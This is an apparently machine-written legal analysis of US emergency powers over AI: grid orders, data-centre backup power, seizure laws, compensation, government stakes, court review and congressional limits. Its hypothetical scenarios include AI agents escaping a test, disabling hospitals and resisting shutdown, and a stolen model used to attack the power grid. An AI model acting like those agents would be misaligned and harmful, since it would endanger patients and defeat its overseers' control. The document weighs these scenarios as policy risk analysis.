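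In May 2025 the Energy Department began using the power to keep old power plants open when grid operators had not asked for help. The first such order covered the J.H. Campbell coal plant in Michigan. The owner received it at the start of a holiday weekend and had to rehire workers and buy coal at inflated prices (Klass and Owen 2026, *The President and the Power Grid*). Within a few months its losses exceeded $100 million.

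The government argued that growing demand, partly from data centres, had created an emergency in the region. According to Notice & Comment, Michigan and the other challengers replied that an emergency is a sudden and imminent problem, and that long-range planning should deal with slow growth. In September 2026 the D.C. Circuit struck the order down. It held that the Secretary can act only when a threat to the grid's reliability needs an urgent response from his own department. The ruling left planned plant closures mainly to state regulators.

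### Data centres' backup generators

The Energy Department's rules in the Electronic Code of Federal Regulations apply section 202(c) to any entity that owns or operates equipment for generating electricity. That includes data centres, which often have dozens of backup diesel generators. In January 2026, before a severe winter storm, Energy Secretary Chris Wright told grid operators that he would make those generators available to prevent blackouts. Mint's *Trump administration taps data centres for backup power ahead of snowstorm* reported that it was unclear whether the plan could work at short notice, since most data centres do not normally supply power to the grid.

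The Department of Energy's *Order No. 202-26-06* (2026), issued on 26 January, let PJM, which operates the country's largest regional grid, direct data centres and other large customers to run their backup generators. PJM could do this only as a last resort, when it was about to cut off ordinary customers or had already reached that stage of emergency. The order exempted generators serving hospitals, emergency call centres, defense sites and similar facilities.

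The department has repeated the measure several times. In May it approved a PJM request to make data centres rely on their own generators during a heatwave, according to E&E News' *DOE allows PJM to curtail data center power to prevent blackouts*. The Department of Energy's *PJM Interconnection, L.L.C. Order No. 202-26-33A Regarding Backup Generation Resources* (2026) extended a similar order on 3 July, the same day PJM asked. According to the extension, PJM had nearly needed the generators the evening before.

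*Emergency order by US to 'prevent blackouts' could affect data centres* (Combs, 2026) reported another order in October. According to UA.News' *US DOE allows PJM to switch data centers to backup power*, the order ran until 16 October, and the Department of Energy estimated that the country had 35 gigawatts of unused backup capacity. That is about a fifth of the peak demand PJM had forecast for 2 July. The Congressional Research Service found it unclear how much anyone had used the backup generators.

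A data centre running on its own generators can keep computing until the fuel runs out. Suppose the cloud provider's site with 100,000 chips draws 150 megawatts, including cooling, or 3,600 megawatt-hours a day. At roughly 70 gallons of diesel per megawatt-hour, it would burn about 252,000 gallons a day, or 28 tanker loads. Running on diesel would be manageable for a few hours but very difficult for a week, especially if other data centres were trying to buy it too.

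Some AI sites have less backup than this. In 2025 Microsoft said its new AI data centre in Atlanta had no on-site generators for its AI chips. A site like that could not follow an order to run its chips on backup generators, so it could only keep using the grid or stop.

### Cutting power to a training run, or guaranteeing it

During a real shortage, the Secretary could probably make grid operators deliver electricity to homes and hospitals before an AI training run. He might also order a data centre with its own power plant to send electricity to the grid, leaving less for its chips. Utilities can usually disconnect a large data centre without disconnecting its neighbours. A 2025 Texas law requires many new large customers to install equipment that lets them be disconnected this way.

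Without a shortage, the Secretary would have little legal basis for cutting off a customer's power. Section 202(c) lets him require deliveries of electricity, but it does not mention forbidding a customer to use it. After the Michigan ruling, the phrase "other causes" would cover a dangerous AI model only if the model threatened the grid. High power use alone does not make a training run a threat to the grid, even if the run might produce a dangerous model next month. In a war, the Secretary would not have to find a shortage, but he would still have to show that his order met an emergency and served the public interest.

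Suddenly disconnecting data centres can also harm the grid. In July 2024 a fault on a power line in northern Virginia led about 60 data centres to switch to backup power at almost the same moment. Demand fell by about 1,500 megawatts, and operators had to act quickly to keep the voltage from rising too far. An order to stop several large training runs would therefore have to give grid operators time to reduce the load in stages.

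The same section could give a data centre priority for a few days. Wallace's proposal in Bloomberg Government for compulsory grid connections goes further and would let new reactors and critical customers skip years of waiting. The section allows temporary connections, but a developer that wants power for years of training has a planning problem much like the one the D.C. Circuit said was not an emergency. A data centre running a model that was helping to restore the grid would have a much better claim. The section also directs only existing electricity and, unlike Defense Production Act (DPA) funding, provides no money for new capacity.

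### Grid security emergencies

Congress added section 215A to the Federal Power Act in 2015 to address attacks on the grid and solar storms. The U.S. Code defines a grid security emergency to include the occurrence or imminent danger of a malicious act "using electronic communication" that could disrupt the devices and networks that the most important parts of the grid depend on. Physical attacks can also qualify, according to the Federal Register (2018), which published the Energy Department's procedures.

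The president must first identify the emergency in a written directive to the Secretary of Energy. The Secretary can then order emergency measures. Under the department's rules in the eCFR, these orders can bind "any owner, user, or operator" of critical electric infrastructure. Utility Dive reports that an order lasts no more than 15 days, though the Secretary can reissue it with the president's authorisation. No president declared such an emergency in the power's first ten years.

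A large data centre connected to the high-voltage grid could count as a "user" under section 215A. If attackers had rented chips in a Virginia data centre to attack the grid with the stolen model, the Secretary would have a strong argument for ordering the utility to disconnect that data centre. Section 215A would be a better basis for this order than section 202(c), because Congress wrote it for attacks and did not require a shortage of electricity.

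The grid emergency power would be of little use after the hospital accident, because the agents disabled hospitals but did not interfere with the grid. A court also might not call their behaviour "malicious" if nobody intended harm. If the agents also began interfering with the grid, the president could at least argue that an agent that deliberately breaks into a control system commits a malicious act, whatever its developer intended.

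### Disconnection after the hospital accident

Closing the networks around the hospitals would block the agents' outside communications, but any copies already inside the hospitals' computers could keep running. Doctors might also lose access to patient records held in the cloud, pharmacies might not receive prescriptions, and the developer could not send its agents a command to stop. Closing mobile networks under the radio power would make it harder to call an ambulance.

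Hospitals have some experience of working without an internet connection. After a ransomware attack in October 2020, the University of Vermont Medical Center disconnected its systems from the internet. Staff worked without electronic records for about a month, and the hospital had to send some cancer patients elsewhere. The attack cost the hospital more than $50 million.

A shared service can spread the harm much further. In February 2024 hackers broke into Change Healthcare, which handles insurance claims and prescriptions for much of the country, and the company disconnected its own systems to contain the attack. When the American Hospital Association surveyed nearly 1,000 hospitals the next month, 74 percent reported a direct effect on patient care, though most of them had not been hacked themselves.

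Closing the cloud provider's data centre would have similar side effects, because the developer shares it with the military and other businesses, possibly including a hospital. It would be much safer for the provider to suspend only the accounts the agents were using, and for the developer to cancel their passwords. Neither company needs an emergency order to do this. The president would need the power to compel action only if a company refused or nobody could tell which accounts the agents controlled, and section 706 would probably not give him that power.

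### Disconnection after the attack on the grid

The foreign attack would let the president proclaim a threat of war and use the wire power. He could close the stations where undersea cables reach the United States. Those cables carry nearly all internet traffic to other continents, so closing the stations might slow the attackers if they were running the stolen model abroad. But they could have rented American servers in advance, and software they had already planted in the grid might need no further instructions. The closure would also cut off banks' overseas payment links and some of the communications of US forces abroad.

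Closing domestic networks could prolong the blackout. Grid operators have private communication lines, but they also rely on telephone companies to coordinate repairs and restart power stations. Telephone companies need electricity themselves, and many cell towers have only a few hours of battery power. Section 215A fits the problem better because the Secretary could use it to order utilities to isolate particular control equipment while the public networks stay open.

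Hospitals would be on backup power by then. They must plan for 96 hours without outside help, but they don't have to store enough fuel to last that long. During Hurricane Sandy in 2012, flooding knocked out backup power at NYU Langone hospital in New York, and staff had to evacuate more than 300 patients. Under section 202(c), the Secretary could order the first available electricity delivered to hospitals if the lines to them still worked. If data centres had to run on diesel at the same time, he would also need to stop them from outbidding hospitals for fuel. Section 202(c) doesn't cover diesel deliveries, but an allocation order under the DPA could.

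## Whether the government could take over a developer, its models or its data centres

Outside a war, a president has almost no legal power to take over an American AI developer. Congress let its broadest seizure law lapse in 1953. Two narrower laws survive, but they exist to supply the armed forces and apply only after a company refuses or fails to fill a government order. The Supreme Court held in 1952 that a president cannot order a seizure on his own authority when no statute allows it.

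### The steel seizure of 1952

During the Korean War, the United Steelworkers union and the steel companies could not agree on a new contract. Neither federal mediation nor a wage board asked to recommend terms could settle the dispute, and the union called a national strike for 12:01 a.m. on 9 April 1952. A few hours before it was due to start, President Truman signed Executive Order 10340, directing Commerce Secretary Charles Sawyer to take possession of most of the country's steel mills and keep them running.

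In the order, which FindLaw reproduces with the justices' opinions, Truman argued that nearly all weapons needed steel, that the atomic energy programme depended on it, and that a stoppage would add to the danger facing soldiers in Korea. He relied on his general powers as president and commander in chief and named no particular statute.

Sawyer made each company's president the government's operating manager, so the same people kept running the mills. But the order let Sawyer set the workers' terms of employment, which the companies and the union were fighting over.

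| Date in 1952 | What happened |
|---|---|
| 8 April | Truman orders the seizure |
| 9 April | He reports it to Congress, which takes no action |
| 30 April | A district court blocks the seizure, and an appeals court suspends that ruling the same day |
| 3 May | The Supreme Court agrees to hear the case |
| 12–13 May | The justices hear argument |
| 2 June | The Court rules against the seizure |

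The Supreme Court ruled 55 days after the order. The vote was six to three, according to Milestone Documents' *Youngstown Sheet and Tube Co. v. Sawyer*. In the district court, according to the same source, a government lawyer had told Judge David Pine that courts had no power to control what a president did in an emergency. Pine disagreed, and the argument hurt the government's case for the rest of the litigation.

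In *Youngstown Co. v. Sawyer* (1952), Justice Hugo Black wrote for the Supreme Court that President Truman's power to seize the steel mills had to come from an act of Congress or the Constitution, and that neither gave it to him. Two statutes allowed seizures under certain conditions, but the government admitted it had not met them, and it called the procedure in one statute "much too cumbersome, involved, and time-consuming".

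Black would probably have ruled the same way if Congress had never considered the subject. Four of the other five justices in the majority gave more weight to what Congress had decided. In 1947, while writing a law on labour disputes, Congress had considered letting presidents seize plants to prevent strikes in an emergency, but the House rejected the idea by more than three to one. Justice Felix Frankfurter also counted at least 16 times since 1916 that Congress had authorised seizures, always with limits. He concluded that Congress had withheld this power from Truman as clearly as if the 1947 law had said so. This history also led Justice Jackson to put the case in the weakest of his three categories.

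The steelworkers then went on strike for 53 days. Arms production suffered, but the country avoided the catastrophe that the government had said even a brief stoppage would cause. A judge might therefore be sceptical of similar predictions about an AI developer.

### Whether AI is different from steel

A president's lawyers would point out that Congress has never voted on seizing an AI developer. They could also cite a question that Frankfurter left open: whether a president could seize property for a short, fixed period that ended automatically unless Congress extended it. After the hospital accident, a president might take control of the developer for 72 hours and ask Congress for a law the same day. That would be his best chance, but it depends on one justice's reservation, and Black's opinion does not allow for it.

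The New Republic's *The Best Safeguard Against Artificial Intelligence Is the Constitution* proposed in 2023 that the president appoint non-voting directors to the boards of companies such as OpenAI. The directors would see every internal document on AI development and report to the president on the risks. The order appointing them would expire after a year unless renewed. The article argues that the steel case would not apply, because steel did not threaten the state and because the AI companies would stay with their owners.

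The first reason is weak. The government also argued in 1952 that the nation was in danger, and the Court still asked whether the president had authority for the seizure. The second is better, since observing a company is much less intrusive than running it. But the president would still need a law allowing him to appoint directors, and he could get most of the same documents under section 705 of the Defense Production Act (DPA).

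The article also claims that the DPA lets a president "conscript" any product with a military use. *A DPA for the 21st Century* (Baker, 2021) describes this belief as common, noting that during the pandemic the mere mention of the Act made some people think the government could use it to nationalise industry. A president can use the Act to have his orders filled first, but not to take ownership of a company or its products.

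### The seizure laws, living and lapsed

Title II of the original DPA let the president requisition materials, property and facilities for national defense, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Defense Production Act*. Levin (2025) told a House committee that this title lapsed on 30 June 1953. Congress repealed it in 2009, according to a note in the U.S. Code's *Defense Production Act of 1950*.

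The repeal of the requisition power would weaken an argument that the Title I power to "allocate" facilities lets a president take possession of a data centre. Congress put allocation and requisition in separate titles in 1950, and it has kept only allocation.

| Law | Trigger | Do weights or software fit? | Does it cover staff? |
|---|---|---|---|
| DPA Title II | None: lapsed in 1953, repealed in 2009 | Possibly, as "property" | No |
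| Selective Service Act, 50 U.S.C. 3816 | A company refuses or fails to fill an order for the armed forces | Doubtful: "articles or materials" | No |
| Industrial mobilisation law, 10 U.S.C. 4882 | War or imminent war, and a company refuses an order | Arguable: "products or materials" | No |
| Ordinary condemnation | Congress has authorised the purchase and provided money | Generally no: mainly land and buildings | No |

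Under section 3816 of Title 50 of the U.S. Code, part of the Selective Service Act of 1948, the president can order articles or materials that Congress has authorised exclusively for the armed forces. If a company refuses the order, delivers late or supplies the wrong quality, the president can take immediate possession of its "plant, mine, or other facility" and operate it, even without a war or an emergency declaration.

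The section would slow down most AI orders because the president must notify two congressional committees and wait for 60 days of continuous session before placing any order above $25 million. At the hypothetical price used earlier of $2 per chip per hour, 50,000 chips cost $2.4 million a day, so he could order ten days of computing without waiting.

But computing time is a service, and the section covers "articles or materials". Model weights may not qualify either. In 2015 a federal appeals court held, in a trade case about dental aligners, that "articles" means physical things and excludes digital files. The government could order a disk containing the weights, though a judge might treat that as an order for the files themselves. In the domestic-accident case the section would not help, because the hospitals are not part of the armed forces.

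The industrial mobilisation law, section 4882 of Title 10 of the U.S. Code (numbered 2538 until 2022), applies "in time of war or when war is imminent". The head of any department can then place an order on the president's behalf, with no spending limit and without notifying Congress. If the company refuses to put the order first, to make what the government wants or to accept a price the department considers reasonable, the government can take its plant.

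After the attack on the power grid, a president could plausibly say that war was imminent and order the developer to supply its model to the military. The word "products" in the law might be broad enough to include software. Taking the data centre would be harder, because the law covers a plant that can manufacture arms, ammunition or "necessary supplies for the armed forces", and the developer would argue that a data centre doesn't manufacture anything.

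The developer could also prevent the seizure by obeying under protest, since the government can take a plant only after a refusal. If the developer rents its chips, as in the earlier example, the plant belongs to the cloud provider, which may not have refused any order.

Condemnation is the process governments ordinarily use to take land for roads and military bases. Once Congress has authorised a purchase, condemnation can be quick, because title passes when the government files a declaration in court and deposits its own estimate of the value. But at a hypothetical price of $40,000 per chip, the provider's 100,000 chips alone would cost $4 billion, and Congress would have to appropriate the money. The statutes also mostly cover land and whatever is attached to it. The owner could argue that servers don't count as attached because workers can unbolt and remove them.

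The two surviving seizure laws are also for production. They let the government operate a plant to make what it ordered, so a president who seized a laboratory in order to close it would be using them for the opposite purpose. (He can confiscate foreign-owned chips after an attack, but that power does not extend to American owners.)

### Controlling knowledge without owning it

The government has older ways to control an invention while leaving it in private hands. Under the Invention Secrecy Act of 1951, the Patent Office must keep an application secret and withhold the patent if a defense agency decides that publication would harm national security. Around 6,000 secrecy orders have been in force in recent years. An order normally lasts up to a year and agencies can renew it, but one in force during a declared national emergency can last until six months after the emergency ends. An inventor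 who discloses the secret can go to prison for up to two years.

A developer can avoid a secrecy order by not applying for a patent. Developers usually protect model weights and training methods as trade secrets, so an order would rarely cover what the government most wanted to control. An order also would not give the government a copy of the model.

The Atomic Energy Act restricts data about the design of nuclear weapons and the production of nuclear material from the moment anyone creates it, even if that person is a private citizen who has never seen a government document. In 1979 the government used this law to get an injunction against *The Progressive*, a magazine that planned to explain how a hydrogen bomb works. The government dropped the case months later, after other publications printed similar information.

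If tests showed that a new model could produce a workable nuclear bomb design, officials could argue that its weights contained restricted data under the Atomic Energy Act and ask a court to stop the developer from releasing them. It is unclear whether weights "contain" a design that the model has never written out. The Institute for Law & AI ranks the Act among the less promising authorities for AI. That seems right, because the Act covers only nuclear information and would not help against agents that disable hospitals or a model that attacks a power grid.

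Patents do not stop the government from using an invention. Under section 1498 of Title 28, if the government or a contractor working with its consent uses a patent without the owner's permission, the owner can sue for reasonable compensation but cannot get an injunction. During the anthrax attacks of 2001, the Secretary of Health and Human Services threatened to buy generic copies of Cipro, an antibiotic that Bayer had patented. Bayer cut its price from $1.77 a tablet to 95 cents.

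Section 1498 also covers copyright, so it could be useful if the government already had a copy of a model. In a crisis, officials who had a copy of Claude could keep running it in ways the contract forbade, since Anthropic cannot turn it off remotely. Anthropic's remedy would probably be money, if it could prove the breach. But section 1498 does not require a developer to hand over weights the government doesn't have.

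### What the government would have to pay

If the government lawfully took a model, it would owe the developer just compensation under the Fifth Amendment. The Supreme Court held in *Ruckelshaus v. Monsanto* (1984) that trade secrets can be property for this purpose, so private weights probably count as property too. Compensation is usually fair market value, which is what a willing buyer would pay a willing seller. Courts exclude any value that comes from the government's own urgent need, so an emergency such as a grid failure wouldn't entitle the developer to a higher price.

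Developers almost never sell frontier models outright, so there is no market price. Suppose the developer trained its model on 40,000 chips for 100 days at $2 per chip per hour, which cost $192 million. Salaries, data and failed experiments cost another $308 million. The model brings in $800 million a month in revenue, half of which pays for running it, and the developer expects to sell access to it for a year before replacing it.

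| Basis for the price | Calculation | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Training cost | $192 million + $308 million | $0.5 billion |
| Lost revenue | $800 million × 12 months | $9.6 billion |
| Lost revenue after running costs | $400 million × 12 months | $4.8 billion |

Lost revenue is more than 19 times the training cost. The government would argue for the training cost, saying that a buyer could train a similar model for that amount. The developer would answer that a buyer would also pay for the customers and the head start. A court would probably reject the revenue figure, because the developer would no longer have to pay to run the model. If a rival had released a better model after three months, the loss would also be nearer $1.2 billion than $4.8 billion.

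The figures would also depend on what the government took. Weights can be copied, so officials could take a copy for military use and let the developer keep selling the model. The developer's loss might then be close to a licence fee. Anthropic's Pentagon agreement, worth up to $200 million over two years, gives a rough idea of how large that fee might be. After the hospital accident, the government would argue that the model's market value had collapsed because nobody would buy it.

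The government would owe something like rent for a temporary takeover, and possibly more. The Army took over a laundry in Omaha during the Second World War, and the Supreme Court held in *Kimball Laundry v. United States* (1949) that the owner could also claim compensation for lost customers. An AI developer's customers could move to a rival within days, so their loss could be the largest part of its claim.

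The government may owe nothing for property it destroys in a war to keep an enemy from using it. In *United States v. Caltex* (1952), the Supreme Court denied compensation to oil companies whose Manila terminals the US Army had blown up as Japanese forces approached. A president who deleted a model's weights to stop an invading army from capturing them could cite that case, but it would help him much less if he deleted them because he distrusted the developer.

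A company also cannot assume it will be paid for an illegal seizure. In 1952 the government said the steel companies could sue for compensation later, but Justice Black replied that earlier cases cast doubt on this. A developer would therefore have good reason to ask for an injunction at once.

### Stakes and contracts

The government can avoid most of these problems if the owner agrees. The Trump administration has taken stakes in 41 companies, according to a Cato Institute count reported in CBS News' *The Trump administration owns stakes in 41 private businesses*. The largest is in the chipmaker Intel, where the government agreed to pay up to $8.9 billion for about 10 percent. Congress did not approve these deals, and analysts quoted in Mint's *See the Trump administration stock portfolio that spans more than 40 companies* said many have "untested legal authority". Courts may never consider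 that authority, because a company that agreed to a deal has little reason to sue.

Agreement can also come under pressure. Trump announced the Intel deal days after calling for the company's chief executive to resign.

On 5 June 2026 Trump said that the government might take stakes in AI developers such as OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI, which would make Americans "a partnership in this revolution" (Lichtenberg 2026, *MAGA hates AI, but Trump agrees with Bernie*). Stakes of 1 to 5 percent were under discussion (Axios 2026, *Trump*). In July, a report said that OpenAI might give the government a 5 percent stake (Deutscher 2026, *OpenAI could reportedly give 5% stake to US government*). Trump later told TIME that he "might" do such deals, though Anthropic had reportedly not discussed one (CoinGape, *Donald Trump Says US Government Might Take Stakes in OpenAI and Anthropic*).

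A stake this small would not let the government stop a training run. The government did not get a board seat with its Intel stake. Its "golden share" in U.S. Steel, however, lets it veto some company decisions. A golden share in a frontier developer could include a veto over releasing a new model, which would restrain the developer more than anything in the seizure laws. The developer would have to agree to it before the crisis.

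Ownership also gives the government a reason not to use its other powers. Axios' *Trump the dealmaker wants a slice of the AI boom* (2026) points out that a stake rewards the government for helping these companies grow. OpenAI has been seeking a valuation of $1.4 trillion, which would make a 5 percent stake worth $70 billion. If a shutdown order cut the company's value by a fifth, the government would lose $14 billion on paper. Tad DeHaven of the Cato Institute compares a government in this position to a referee with a stake in one of the teams.

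Senator Bernie Sanders introduced a bill on 18 June that would give the public a 50% stake in the largest AI companies (Sen. Bernie Sanders's office, *Sanders Introduces Legislation to Create $7 Trillion AI Sovereign Wealth Fund*). Companies with more than $200 million in annual AI sales would pay a one-time tax in shares (Roll Call, *Sovereign wealth fund tax on AI companies unveiled by Sanders*, 2026). Since Congress would be acting, the steel case would be no obstacle. The politics are much harder because the president can veto the bill, even though Democrats won control of Congress in November.

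Others want full public ownership. Ackerman (2026), in *We Need to Nationalize the AI Companies*, likens AI to a weapon of mass destruction and argues that it is too dangerous to leave to a few very rich men. R Street Institute's *The United States Must Reject Government Control of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) replies that people call for central control in every technological revolution. Emil Michael, the official who led the Pentagon's talks with Anthropic, also opposes government stakes. "We don't want government to get in the middle," he said in September, according to BOL News' *Pentagon’s Emil Michael urges Trump administration to reject government stakes*.

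Ackerman is right that the government would not let a private company own nuclear warheads. But nationalisation would move power from a small group to whoever was president, and the Pentagon's treatment of Anthropic is a reason to worry about that.

A contract with a developer would probably be more useful to the government in a crisis than owning shares in it. The government could pay in advance for the right to use a fixed amount of the developer's computing at short notice, or to have its engineers on call. It could also pay for the right to send in its own managers if the developer lost control of its AI agents. Lawyers could settle the price and the limits on use before any crisis.

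### Weights without engineers

Even a lawful seizure might not get the government a working AI developer. A frontier model needs software to run it across thousands of chips, filters to catch dangerous requests, and people who can work out why it fails. It also goes out of date within months, so most of a developer's long-term value is in the staff who can build the next one.

None of the seizure laws lets the government force a developer's staff to stay. The Thirteenth Amendment forbids forced labour, and the DPA's priority power expressly excludes "contracts of employment", as Baker notes. Truman's seizure of the steel mills worked for a few weeks because the managers kept working and the steelworkers wanted to be paid. AI researchers have more choice, and might readily leave a nationalised laboratory. When OpenAI's board dismissed Sam Altman in November 2023, more than 700 of about 770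 employees threatened to move to Microsoft, and he was back within five days.

The government could try to hire a developer's staff. Section 703 of the Defense Production Act lets agencies recruit outside the normal civil service rules and pay higher salaries. Section 710 lets them take on unpaid experts and train a reserve of executives for emergencies. But the Institute for Law & AI reports that the reserve has no active units and that many consider it a failure after years of poor funding and management. Even with the higher salaries allowed under section 703, federal pay is far below what the leading developers offer.

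Contracting is more promising. The government has owned the nuclear weapons laboratory at Los Alamos since 1943, but outside organisations have always run it, starting with the University of California. That arrangement drew in scientists who might never have joined the civil service. But they were also motivated by a war against a shared enemy, and researchers whose company the government had just seized might be less willing to take part.

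How much the president would need the developer's engineers depends on the task. Running a finished model for a few weeks to defend the grid might require only the cloud companies that already host it for customers. Training a successor would require the developer's own researchers. Finding escaped agents after the hospital accident would also require them, because the people who designed the test would know best how the agents behave. The president would need their help within hours, and would be more likely to get it by asking than by seizing their employer.

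## What courts and Congress could stop, and how quickly

A federal court could block an emergency order against an AI developer within days, although a short-lived order might have served its purpose by then. Congress is slower because the president can veto its attempt to end an emergency, and overriding the veto takes a two-thirds vote in both chambers.

### Getting an order before a judge

To sue, a developer must have standing, which means showing that the order harms it and that a court could fix the harm. A company that officials have told to stop its tests can easily show both. Customers who lose a service they pay for may have standing too.

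The developer would first ask for a temporary restraining order, which a judge can grant the same day and which normally lasts up to 14 days. It would then seek a preliminary injunction to block the government until the case ends. For both, the judge considers who is likely to win, whether the developer would suffer harm that money can't repair, and what the public interest requires. In *Winter v. NRDC* (2008), the Supreme Court let the Navy continue sonar training that might injure whales because the public interest in a trained fleet outweighed that harm. After the hospital accident, government lawyers would argue that protecting patients outweighs the harm to the developer, which would be very persuasive while the hospitals were still down.

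The timing of past challenges to emergency measures has varied widely. The days in the table run from the announcement or publication of each measure.

| Measure | First ruling against it | Supreme Court ruling against it |
|---|---|---|
| Steel seizure, 1952 | 22 days | 55 days |
| Vaccine-or-test rule for large employers, 2021 | 1 day | 69 days |
| Worldwide tariffs, 2025 | 56 days | 324 days |

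In all three cases an appeals court suspended or lifted the first ruling, so the government could continue until the Supreme Court decided. The government can refund tariffs, but it can't restore a developer's position after rivals have had ten months to move ahead.

An injunction may also help only the company that asked for it. In *Trump v. CASA* (2025), the Supreme Court held that judges generally cannot use injunctions to protect people who are not part of the case. If one developer won, the others might have to bring their own suits. Courts sometimes rule on an order that has already ended if the government is likely to repeat it, but the ruling would help the developer only against a future order.

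### Whether an emergency exists, and what the statute allows

Judges rarely question whether an emergency exists, because the president has intelligence they lack and people could die if a judge guesses wrong. The Trump administration has argued that only the president can decide whether there is an emergency, according to Libertarian Guide's *My New Dispatch Article on Judicial Review of Emergency Powers*, which reproduces a post by Ilya Somin, a law professor who helped bring the tariff case.

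Judges are more willing to ask whether a statute permits what the president ordered, because interpreting statutes is their ordinary work and doesn't require them to decide how dangerous the situation is. Notice & Comment's *Learning Resources and the New Emergency Law*, by Elena Chachko of Berkeley Law, traces how courts have become stricter about this. The Supreme Court blocked President Biden's pandemic ban on evictions and his vaccine rule for employers, as well as President Trump's tariffs. In these cases the government was using an old law in a new way, on a subject that Congress had dealt with more specifically elsewhere. Using the Defense Production Act (DPA) to stop a training run would also apply an old law in a new way, but Congress has passed no specific law on training runs that the president would be bypassing.

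Some statutes also set factual conditions that a judge can check. Diamond cites a Trump-appointed judge who blocked Trump's use of National Guard troops in Oregon because his reasons were "untethered to facts". Five courts stopped the administration from halting offshore wind projects, despite its claims about national security. The International Emergency Economic Powers Act (IEEPA) requires that a threat come largely from abroad, which judges can also check. The Defense Production Act's (DPA) emergency funding waiver sets no such condition, and Diamond thinks this may leave a court with no law to apply.

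Under one proposal, judges would take a "harder look" at emergency orders by hearing evidence and examining whether officials gave their real reasons. This would help a developer that suspected the government of using the crisis as a pretext to punish it. But such hearings could take weeks, and the government would resist explaining in court how it had traced an attack.

### Exemptions from administrative law

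Most challenges to federal agencies rely on the Administrative Procedure Act of 1946. It lets a court set aside a decision that is unlawful or "arbitrary and capricious", which roughly means badly reasoned. The act does not cover the president, so a developer would normally sue the department that carried out the order.

Congress exempted export controls from almost all of this Act, including its provisions on court review. A developer that received a letter like the one about Fable 5 therefore could not use the Act to argue that officials had ignored the evidence, but it could still claim that the Commerce Department had violated the Constitution or gone far outside its powers. The second claim is very hard to win. In *Nuclear Regulatory Commission v. Texas* (2025), the Supreme Court called it "essentially a Hail Mary pass", because the challenger must show that the agency did something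 a statute specifically prohibits. A good argument that using a model is not an export might still fail that test.

The Defense Production Act gives the government less protection from court challenges. Its regulations are exempt from the Administrative Procedure Act's rules on public comment, but courts can still review them. Anyone challenging an emergency electricity order must ask the Energy Department to reconsider before going to an appeals court. The challengers in the Michigan coal plant case won about 16 months after the first order, and the plant had to stay open in the meantime.

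### Whether AI is protected speech

A free-speech claim can succeed even against export controls, because Congress cannot exempt an agency from the First Amendment. Courts are especially suspicious of prior restraints, which are government orders that forbid speech before it is published.

The argument that software is speech comes from the encryption disputes of the 1990s. According to Lawfare, Daniel Bernstein, a doctoral student at Berkeley, wanted to share an encryption program he had written, called Snuffle. The government, which then treated encryption software as a weapon, told him he needed an export licence. In 1999 a Ninth Circuit panel held that source code, the form of a program that people write and read, was expression, and that the licensing system was an unlawful prior restraint. The full court withdrew that opinion to rehear the case, but the government relaxed its rules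 before the rehearing. In 2000 the Sixth Circuit also held that source code is protected. EFF, a digital rights group that supported Bernstein, now relies on this history to oppose export controls on AI models.

The government replies that it regulates what software does, not what it expresses. That argument succeeded in *Universal City Studios v. Corley* (2001), a case about a program that unlocked DVDs. The Second Circuit accepted that the code was speech but upheld an order against posting it, because the order targeted the code's function. Under that test, the government needs a substantial interest unrelated to suppressing ideas, and it must not restrict much more speech than necessary. Protecting a power grid would easily count as such an interest, so a developer could lose even after proving that its weights were speech.

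The Lawfare article argues that weights don't qualify as speech because programmers use source code to explain ideas to each other, while weights only instruct a machine. This argument is strong because nobody reads weights to learn an author's opinion. But researchers do study published weights to learn how models work, so a total ban on publishing them would restrict some scientific communication. A court might prefer to avoid deciding whether weights are speech by interpreting the exemptions for information broadly. Harvard Law Review notes that the exemptions for published software and informational materials both reflect First Amendment values.

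A model's answers look much more like speech than its weights do. In *AI and the First Amendment*, Barthold (2026) argues that they are speech, and that otherwise the government would decide which answers AI may give. *How does the First Amendment govern liability for AI?* by the free-speech group FIRE draws on an older case in which the Ninth Circuit refused to hold the publisher of a mushroom guide liable after two people who trusted it needed liver transplants. FIRE accepts that the comparison may not work for an AI agent that takes actions in the world.

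No appeals court has settled how the First Amendment applies to AI output, and trial courts have been cautious. In May 2025 a federal judge in Florida said she was not yet prepared to hold that a chatbot's output was speech. In his August 2026 ruling in *Meta v. Bonta*, Judge Edward Davila did not regard social media feeds as the companies' own speech because he saw them as "a mirror that reflects back to users their own perceived interests", as quoted in Mondaq's *The Pipe, Not The Posts*. That June, a California state judge had distinguished harm caused by a platform's design from harm caused by its content. Mondaq's *What The Social Media Addiction Cases Foreshadow For AI Tort Litigation* predicts that people suing AI companies will use the same distinction. Law360's *Widow Says Free Speech Can't Shield OpenAI In Shooting Suit* reports that OpenAI has raised a First Amendment defence in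 a suit over a shooting at Florida State University, and that the victim's widow contests it.

Davila's reasoning fits AI models poorly because a developer trains its model to give some answers and refuse others. That training is closer to the editorial choices the Supreme Court protected in *Moody v. NetChoice* (2024). The distinction between design and content would be more useful to the government, because an order to repair a security flaw concerns design.

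A developer's strongest free-speech claim would be against a ban on publishing model weights or answering certain questions. Its claim would be weak against an order to stop the test that caused the hospital accident, because breaking into a hospital network is not expression. A developer could also claim that officials were punishing it for criticizing them, as Anthropic did successfully in one court and unsuccessfully in another.

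### How Congress ends an emergency

Congress could once end an emergency without the president's signature, but after *INS v. Chadha* it amended the National Emergencies Act to require a joint resolution, which the president can veto. One such resolution, the U.S. House of Representatives' *Relating to a national emergency by the President on February 1, 2025* (2026), is a single sentence.

The Act sets deadlines to keep leaders from stalling a resolution. A committee has 15 days to report it, and the full chamber then has three days to vote. The other chamber then follows the same steps, so the two can take up to 36 days in total. If they pass different versions, a joint committee has six days to agree on one, and both chambers have six more to vote on it. ASA's *Update on Tariffs* (2025) notes that the Senate does not need its usual 60 votes.

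But each chamber can change its own rules. Speaker Mike Johnson used such a change to prevent House votes on the tariff emergencies, according to the Los Angeles Times' *House votes to slap back Trump's tariffs on Canada* (2026). His effort to keep blocking them failed in February 2026, when three Republicans joined the Democrats.

| Emergency | House vote to end it | Senate vote to end it | Outcome |
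|---|---|---|---|
| Southern border, first attempt (2019) | 245–182 | 59–41 | Trump vetoed it, and the House fell 38 votes short of an override (248–181) |
| Southern border, second attempt (2019) | 236–174 | 54–41 | Trump vetoed it, and the Senate fell 7 votes short (53–36) |
| Energy (February 2025) | None | 47–52 | Failed |
| Brazil (October 2025) | None by the end of that month | 52–48 | Did not become law |
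| Canada (October 2025 and February 2026) | 219–211 | 50–46 | The chambers passed separate resolutions |
| Trade deficits, used for worldwide tariffs (October 2025) | None by the end of that month | 51–47 | Did not become law |

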